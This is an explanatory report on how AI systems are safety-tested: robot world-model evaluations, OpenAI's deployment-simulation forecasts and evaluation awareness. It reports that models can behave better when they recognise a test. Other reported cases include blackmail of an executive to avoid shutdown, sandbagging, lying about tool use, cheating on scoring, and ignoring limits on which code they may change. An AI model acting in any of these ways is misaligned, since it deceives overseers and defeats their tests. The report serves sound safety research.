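### The right order with the wrong rates

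L4 asks for a correlation, which can be perfect even when every predicted success rate is wrong. In this invented example, a developer tests four policies in reality and in a generated world:

| Policy | Real success rate | Generated success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| B | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| C | 40% | 85% | +45 points |
| D | 20% | 80% | +60 points |

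*Pearson's correlation*, $r$, measures how closely the pairs of rates fit a straight line. It equals 1 whenever the pairs lie exactly on a rising line, as these four do. *Spearman's correlation* applies the same calculation to the ranks and is also 1.

Robotics researchers often add the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, which measures how serious the ranking mistakes are:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \left( \left|R_i - R_j\right| \cdot v_{ij} \right)$$

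Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the generated world ranks policies $i$ and $j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula finds the largest difference in real success rate among the pairs ranked in the wrong order, then averages these values over all policies. In the example MMRV is 0, the best possible score. If the generated rates of A and B were swapped, both policies would have a violation of 0.2, and MMRV would be $(0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.1$.

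A developer who wants the best of the four policies would correctly choose A. But a developer who requires a success rate of at least 75% would release all four, including one that fails four times out of five.

The generated rates can be corrected by fitting a line to some real results, but the correction holds only for policies that behave like those used to fit the line. In the OpenVLA results, a line fitted to the four sets of tasks with the original policy would raise a generated rate of 50% to about 73%, but the true rate for the policy with a little noise was 9%.

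### Comparisons with real robots

Choromanski and colleagues ran more than 1,600 real-world trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot, covering five tasks. In the main comparison, they ran 80 combinations of scene and instruction both in reality and in the Veo world model. The world model ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

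They then changed the scenes by adding coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects to pick up, and made matching changes on the real table. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that new objects would cause the most trouble and extra toys the least ($r = 0.86$, MMRV 0.06). The predicted success rates were again too low. This kind of error can hide dangers, because if the generated robot fails to pick up a knife, the test can't show whether it would have dropped the knife on someone.

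In *WorldGym*, a later version of the OpenVLA work, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues report that success rates in their world model "highly correlate" with real ones and that the model preserves the ranking of policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which repeated the test with other world models, reports that the real rates for one group of 17 tasks came from an earlier published study. In both studies, an AI model scored each run from three frames, taken at the start, middle and end, so it could see that a carrot had reached the plate but could easily miss a collision on the way.

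Some of the highest correlations come from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports $r = 0.983$ and MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, each with 90 matched real sessions. But the world model received the policies' action sequences in advance, so the policies never had to react to generated video, and mistakes in the video could not cause further mistakes in their actions.

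Other comparisons are small. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks, with five real runs of each combination, or 45 in total. Even a random ranking of three policies would be correct one time in six. Both of the paper's world models made the tasks too easy, the opposite of what Choromanski and colleagues found.

The results also depend on which policies are compared. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a world model ranked eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points, but their success rates in the reference simulator varied widely, from 29% to 85%. A second world model had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 but underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits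 a flaw in the generated world.

### Finding out how a policy fails

Safety engineers also need to know how and when a policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator, using five policies on each of 20 tasks. For success rates, the best world model's average within-task correlation with the simulator was 0.597, compared with 0.942 for a second run of the simulator itself. For the stage at which policies failed, such as grasping or placing an object, no world model exceeded 0.095. A developer relying on these models could therefore work on the wrong part of a policy.

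The world models also missed sudden failures. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of nearby conditions, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. This is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs, because a world model that put the same sudden failure at a slightly different angle would show little change between the two chosen points. But a developer relying on that world model would still conclude that the policy was safe at an angle where it always failed.

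Generated worlds are more useful for finding dangers that people can then check. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into pictures of the robot's table. When told to grab a red block quickly, the generated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still lying on it. The researchers then recreated both scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. These were selected examples, so they don't show how many hazards the world model would miss, but each gave the developers a real fault to fix without first putting anyone at risk.

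## Can replaying real conversations predict how often a new model will misbehave?

A developer that already has users can test an unreleased model on real conversations instead of inventing them. It takes conversations that people had with its current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. OpenAI calls this "deployment simulation". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the misbehaviour this method finds before a release matches the misbehaviour that occurs afterwards.

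Because the users' messages and the mix of requests are real, the method avoids the excessive politeness of simulated users, and testers don't have to guess how many people will be confused or angry. But the recorded users cannot respond to what the new model writes.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
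2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and a language model uses it to label the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast, which the researchers freeze.
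5. After the release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

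The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, other companies' software built on the models, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts may not hold for any of these.

### The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecast

OpenAI ran this study on its own models, with its own graders and private data. To limit their freedom to pick favourable results, Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 forecast, recording their predictions and statistical tests before looking at the outcome. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

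The researchers registered the first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they made the new forecasts without knowing the outcome, but those forecasts did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the predictions "pre-registered" without mentioning the update. After seeing the real rates, the researchers also corrected two errors in the data, and both corrections made their method look worse.

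The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first was that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The second was based on OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This test covers nine of the 20 categories, and the researchers used earlier models' results to convert its scores into rates.

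| Version of the forecasts | Closer than "nothing changes" | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, after release but blind | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with corrected data | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage. The March forecasts, the only ones available before the release, did not clearly beat either alternative. The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts in the final analysis, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. They found no support for their main hypothesis, that the simulation beats "nothing changes".

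### Why "nothing changes" was hard to beat

The preregistered test penalised each forecast $p$ according to how improbable it made the real result. If the graders labelled $K$ of $N$ real replies, the penalty was:

$$L(p) = -\frac{K \ln p + (N - K)\ln(1 - p)}{N}$$

The researchers averaged the penalty over all 20 categories, so the common ones had the most influence. Two of them almost cancelled out, as Williams and colleagues' figures per 100,000 replies show:

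| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |

The simulation was far off on fabricated facts, where little had changed, but nearly right about a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a developer would have wanted to know about. The failed test therefore shows that the simulation's errors were large enough to offset what it got right, not that the simulation is useless.

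Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates (20 categories for each of three releases), the study found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, on which tenfold differences count equally whether the rates are high or low. This high correlation also needs careful interpretation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that puts them in the right order will correlate well. GPT-5.4, for example, produced disallowed sexual content about 24 times as often as extremist content. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the "nothing changes" forecast. The typical error is also about the same for both, roughly a factor of 1.5.

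### Predicting a rise or a fall

The simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because its extremism prompts produced no unsafe replies from either model. Over all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

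The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the first of these results (92% against 54%) but did not mention the failed test against "nothing changes".

Before a release, a developer can see only which changes the simulation forecasts, so it needs to know how often those forecasts are right. Going by the rounded rates in the paper, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases in these nine categories, and it got the direction right in 10 of those 12. Its forecasts of the size of the change were less reliable. For example, it forecast that the rate of unsafe content about self-harm would fall by more than 80% with GPT-5.2, but the real rate fell by about 10%.

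The direction of change is easier to predict partly because the researchers had simulated rates for both the old and new models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out.

### The calculator-hacking error

GPT-5.1 showed a new behaviour that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the traffic they studied. They later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour before the release. They call this "limited positive evidence", since it concerns one fairly common failure and does not show how many rarer ones the audit would miss.

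The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned the same behaviour. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected a large fall, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

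To find the source of such errors, they also replayed conversations that people had with GPT-5.4 after its release, with GPT-5.4 itself writing the replies again. This splits the total error into two parts:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{rate in replayed old conversations}}{\text{rate in replayed new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{rate in replayed new conversations}}{\text{real rate}}$$

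The old conversations are those that people had with GPT-5.2, and the forecast is the rate of misbehavior when they are replayed. GPT-5.4 writes the replies in every case. The first fraction measures the effect of changes in what people ask and in the earlier replies, because the replay conditions are the same in its numerator and denominator. The second fraction measures what Williams and colleagues call environment fidelity. Its numerator and denominator use the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any difference between them must come from the replay conditions.

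Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, replaying the new conversations gives 10, and replaying the old ones gives 20. The replay environment cuts the estimate to a quarter of the real rate, and using old conversations instead of new ones doubles that estimate. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the real rate.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers had generated the replayed replies with different software from what serves real users, and they suspect this engineering shortcut was the main cause. They say they have since fixed it. Under the Pentagon's rule that data used to correct a simulation cannot also validate it, they would need a later release to show that the fix worked.

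Changes in the conversations mattered less here, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released three months apart. Rates of misbehaviour also varied from week to week under a single model. In the median category, they varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during that time. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would probably have improved the forecasts.

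### Whether the model can tell a replay from real use

A replayed conversation contains few of the usual signs of a test. To measure this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write replies in replayed conversations and in ordinary tests of coding, mathematics and alignment. Other copies of GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts, along with records of real use, and judged whether each was a test. Monitoring programs also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how it is overseen.

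| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test, when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Most of the ordinary tests were recognizable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When GPT-5.2 mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

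Both measures based on the model's reasoning were slightly lower in the replays than in real use. One reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because models tend to mention being tested when something unexpected happens, such as a tool error, and replays without simulated tools contain fewer of these events.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that it had begun itself. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect that they differ from its own. The results also come from ordinary chats, which give the model little to examine besides the text.

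### Replaying agents that use tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. Rather than let an unreleased model act on the live systems, Williams and colleagues had a language model write the tools' responses, as in ToolEmu, but gave it four kinds of help:

- It could see the original run, so an identical command could get an identical result, including any temporary fault.
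- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands on this copy when they did not need outside services.
- It could search a database of past tool calls and their results.
- It could read from live services but not change anything on them.

The test used about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees. GPT-5.4 saw two endings of the same task, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

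GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the result, and the researchers had tuned its instructions for both roles over eight rounds. A different judge might find differences that GPT-5.4 misses. A more useful test is whether the simulation reproduces the rate of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in real internal use, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". Williams and colleagues also forecast rates for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but did not report how the forecasts compared with its real rates. More capable models are also likely to approach tasks differently, which makes the original run less helpful.

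### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

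In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. An auditor could use such forecasts to tell common failures from rare ones, but could hardly use them to check whether a rate had doubled. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than in the others. This is unsurprising, because two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

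Auditors also usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can hardly detect such concealment without reading the chain of thought.

Public data also let researchers compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies it judged misaligned. Anthropic's researchers had also assessed 11 of these models with Petri, and for those 11 the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (Spearman correlation 0.973). This is puzzling, because Petri is designed to provoke serious misbehaviour and WildChat consists of everyday requests. One explanation is that everyday behaviour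 predicts serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a less encouraging one, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may grade OpenAI's models more leniently. They tried a different judge, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the comparison cannot rule out this bias.

### What the replays leave out

Each replay ends after one reply, so it doesn't show what the user would have done next. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But users' reactions can reveal failures that no grader was looking for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find unknown misbehaviour from these reactions, which single-reply replays don't include.

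Testing a single reply may also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. If a new model would gradually encourage a lonely user to depend on it, the replay will not show this, because the old model wrote the earlier replies. The simulation forecast 10.6 cases of harmful emotional reliance per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 32.1. The missing build-up could partly explain the gap, although the study did not test this.

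Old conversations also lack requests that only the new model can handle. If a release adds a tool or makes the model good at something it used to fail at, people will start asking for different things. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after such a change.

Replaying conversations also cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages, and it recommends adversarial tests for rare and severe risks.

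The comparison with real use can also mislead, because the same graders label the replies before and after the release. If they overlook a subtle kind of deception in both, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are too low. The graders rely heavily on the chain of thought to detect deception, and this may be getting harder. OpenAI reports that the "monitorability" of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

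### Use in later releases

OpenAI has used the method before releasing newer models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially break the harassment policy if the product had no other safeguards. It describes the method as "still experimental" and says that some estimates have "significant biases". The simulation indicated an increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had led the graders to flag replies wrongly.

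The same system card reports a replay of internal coding work. GPT-5.5 seemed slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. Reviewers sorted the flagged cases into recurring patterns, and some of these patterns had become significantly more common. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. A developer can work on problems like these even if the estimated rates are wrong.

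The method gave a clearer warning about the next model, GPT-5.6. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the observations of its misbehaviour came from deployment simulation. These included the model getting around restrictions and sometimes lying to users, far more often than GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat part of the study, but they would need OpenAI's private records to check the forecasts against real use.

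## What is a test worth if the system recognises it?

GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all ordinary tests, but it rarely took replayed conversations for tests. A language model can detect signs of a test, such as a passenger called John Doe, and act differently because of them. Engineers in older fields hardly ever face this problem, since a wing cannot detect that it is in a wind tunnel and a rib plate bends the same way in a laboratory as in a patient. The closest parallel is research on people. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluation awareness to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being studied.

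### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a passed test should raise a tester's confidence. A pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by this factor:

$$F = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose that a safe system always passes. An unsafe system misbehaves in half of the tests that it takes for real use, and behaves well in every test that it recognises. If it recognises a share $r$ of tests, it passes a single test with probability $r + \frac{1}{2}(1-r) = \frac{1+r}{2}$. After $n$ independent tests, all passed, the factor is:

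$$F_n = \left(\frac{2}{1+r}\right)^n$$

The table gives the results for ten tests. The last column is for a tester who initially thought the system was as likely to be safe as unsafe.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that an unsafe system passes all ten | Factor | Probability of safety after ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 18 | 95% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.7 | 63% |
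| 99% | 95% | 1.05 | 51% |

If the system never recognises a test, ten passes are strong evidence that it is safe, with a factor of about 1,000. If it recognises 99% of tests, ten passes provide almost no evidence, and the tester would need nearly 1,400 tests to reach the same factor.

More tests help only because the calculation assumes that the system recognises each test independently of the others. In practice, one model may write all the test scenarios and repeat its habits in each. Suppose that, with probability $r$, the system recognises all of the tests, and that otherwise it recognises none. The factor is then

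$$F_n = \frac{1}{r + (1-r)\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n}$$

and can never exceed $1/r$. With $r$ at 90%, it is 1.11 after ten tests and still 1.11 after a thousand. A tester in this position would learn more from a few tests of a quite different kind.

In this example, a single failure would still prove the system unsafe, because safe systems never fail. Recognising the test therefore weakens a pass as evidence more than it weakens a failure, unless recognition can also make a safe system fail.

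### Does recognition change what a model does?

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) offers some early evidence that it does. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test.

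The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because Claude sorted the runs itself. Something else that varied between runs, such as how closely it had reasoned about the emails, could have influenced both its verdict and its decision. The evidence would be stronger if the experimenter decided which runs contained a sign of a test.

In November 2026 the blogger peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had just released, on a task with a planted opportunity to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the start of the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

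The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line is also blunter than anything a careful tester would leave in a prompt. Still, peralice found another sign that planted traps make Fable 5.2 look better behaved than it is. On a set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have a flaw, it exploited the flaw. Peralice has the impression that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often.

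Anthropic's own examination of the underlying model supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

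If the judge is right, the model's recognition of the test shaped at least one of its choices in 43% of the audits. As cheema complains, the card gives almost no information about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. A choice could be as small as the wording of a reply. Readers therefore can't use the 43% to correct the audit's other scores.

### When recognition makes a model look worse

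OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Testers usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives figures from a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models' results in a test called "Respecting warnings" with their results in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

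The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs in which they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. This makes sense because a warning inside a file looks much like an instruction that an attacker has hidden there, and a model that expects an attack may ignore the warning.

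Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. The test was still useful for comparing models, since models with better scores also tended to do better in real use. But a failure in such a test no longer proves that a system is unsafe, because a system that respects real warnings might fail by misjudging what the testers wanted.

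### Changing the belief inside the model

Researchers can also try to directly change a model's belief about whether it is being tested. In *activation steering*, they find a pattern in the model's internal activity that differs between tests and real use, then add or subtract that pattern while the model runs. Feng and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026, by Anthropic among others, in which steering changed safety-related behaviour. Anthropic has also included such experiments in its release documents. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity, then studied the effect of suppressing it.

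These experiments test cause and effect better than Claude's sorting of its own runs did, but the pattern researchers remove may do more than represent "this is a test". If it overlaps with the pattern that makes a model refuse harmful requests, removing it will make the model less safe even if beliefs about tests have no effect on its behaviour.

Feng and colleagues found such an overlap in an open model, QwQ-32B. They compared the sentences in its reasoning that described the situation as a test with the rest of its reasoning, and picked out the 5,000 *neurons* (single units of its internal activity) whose activity differed most. They then held those neurons at the level they usually have in other text. Across several models and sets of test questions, between 12.6% and 51.8% of answers mentioned a test before this change, and at most 1.4% did afterwards. In QwQ-32B, the change also reduced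 refusals of harmful requests.

The fall in refusals had more than one source:

- The missing statements about tests explained only 4–10% of it. Refusals also fell in answers that had never mentioned a test.
- About half came from the overlap with refusal. When Feng and colleagues preserved the part of the neurons' output that supports refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of tests stayed rare.
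- Unspoken recognition could account for some of the remainder, but so could other overlaps that the experiment did not isolate.

An earlier steering experiment could therefore have made the effect of recognition look at least twice as large as it was, if its pattern overlapped in the same way. Nobody knows whether the same proportions hold for the much larger models that companies release.

The direction of the effect also differs between models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, while sending it harmful requests. Attacks succeeded about 7.5 percentage points more often when the researchers steered the model towards "evaluation", and less often when they steered it towards "deployment". Steering with random patterns had no such effect, which shows that the result depended on the chosen pattern but does not rule out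 an overlap between that pattern and refusal.

### Saying "this is a test" is a poor measure

Many tests of evaluation awareness only count how often a model says it is being tested. Feng and colleagues' result shows that saying so may have little effect on what the model does next. A tester who deletes such statements, or trains a model not to make them, would remove the visible sign of awareness but leave most of the behaviour unchanged.

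A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can distinguish tests from real use internally while rarely mentioning the difference. The rate $r$ in the calculation above should include this unstated recognition, so counting only the model's statements about being tested may give a value that is far too low.

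Even the visible signs that models recognise tests are increasing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

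### Recognition without deception

A model can recognise a test without trying to deceive anyone. Feng and colleagues examined three stages in the training of OLMo 3, another open model. Mentions of tests were about equally common after the first two stages but much more common after the third, which trained the model on tasks whose answers a program can check. A model trained heavily on such tasks could simply come to expect them.

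The system may also be trying to please. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to be more sycophantic, or more inclined to give people what they seem to want, made them better at noticing signs of a test. Steering a model towards sycophancy raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering it towards scheming, or pursuing hidden goals.

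The model's motive does not change what a pass is worth. A model that behaves well to please a tester may stop when no tester seems to be present, and its good intentions would not help the airline's passengers. But the motive does affect how testers should interpret a failure, because a model that is eager to please may stage a dramatic betrayal if it thinks researchers are hoping for one, although it would never do so in real use.

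A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring, but a model that recognises the test could mislead testers by doing badly on purpose, which is known as *sandbagging*. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report discusses this possibility. A model might sandbag to improve its chance of release or to reduce its monitoring.

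### Contrived scenarios

A broader objection to the blackmail experiment is that such scenarios are too artificial to show anything about real use. Anthropic designed the emails to rule out every harmless alternative. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic did this so that misbehaviour would take one form that it could count and compare across models. It says that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them, that these exact scenarios are unlikely to occur, and that it knew of no such case in real use.

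The 96% rate is therefore specific to this dilemma, and small changes can alter such rates. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone with the standard prompt, but it blackmailed someone in 12% of runs after Anthropic made a small addition.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They say the earlier researchers attributed too many human traits to the apes, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes. The comparison applies only partly to the blackmail experiment. Anthropic counted outcomes over 100 runs per model and included a control with no threat to the model and no conflict over goals, in which no model misbehaved. But although the messages can fairly be called blackmail, they do not establish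 that the model wanted to survive.

A theory would also have to link the scenario to a real danger. Someone would need to argue that a similar situation could arise, that the model would receive similar messages, that it would respond as it did in the test, and that its response would do harm. The third step is in doubt if the model recognises the test, because it may not respond the same way in a real situation. If a model treats an implausible story as fiction and plays the villain, its blackmail is poor evidence even for the modest claim that the system can fail in this way.

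Claude misbehaved less when it said that the scenario was a test, which counts somewhat against that explanation. If it had been acting out a story, it should have misbehaved more. So the scenario's artificiality may have made Claude look safer than it would have been in a convincing version.

In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic tested more ordinary kinds of misconduct that are easier to connect with work agents already do, such as altering records, hiding a change to some code and mislabelling a transcript. Anthropic also mentions substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. That progress is hard to interpret because the scenario has been public since 2025, and newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it. A good result could therefore come from better behaviour or from recognising the scenario.

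### When a model takes real use for a test

Mistaking real use for a test can itself be dangerous. According to Infobae, the six models in OpenAI's study wrote that they were in a test in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. A model that is careless when it thinks nothing is real could harm someone. Claude, for example, attacked real companies that it took for part of an exercise.

Both mistakes affect how far a test result will be from the real rate. Let $h_T$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, and $h_R$ the rate when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises a share $r$ of tests and mistakes a share $q$ of real uses for tests, then:

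$$\text{real rate} - \text{test rate} = (r - q)(h_R - h_T)$$

Suppose that $h_T$ and $h_R$ are peralice's 7% and 34%, and that the model recognises 70% of tests and mistakes 10% of real uses for tests. The test would show misbehaviour in about 15% of runs, while the real rate would be about 31%. The formula assumes that the model is always certain whether it is being tested, rightly or wrongly, and that the tests otherwise match real use, so it covers only one of several sources of error.

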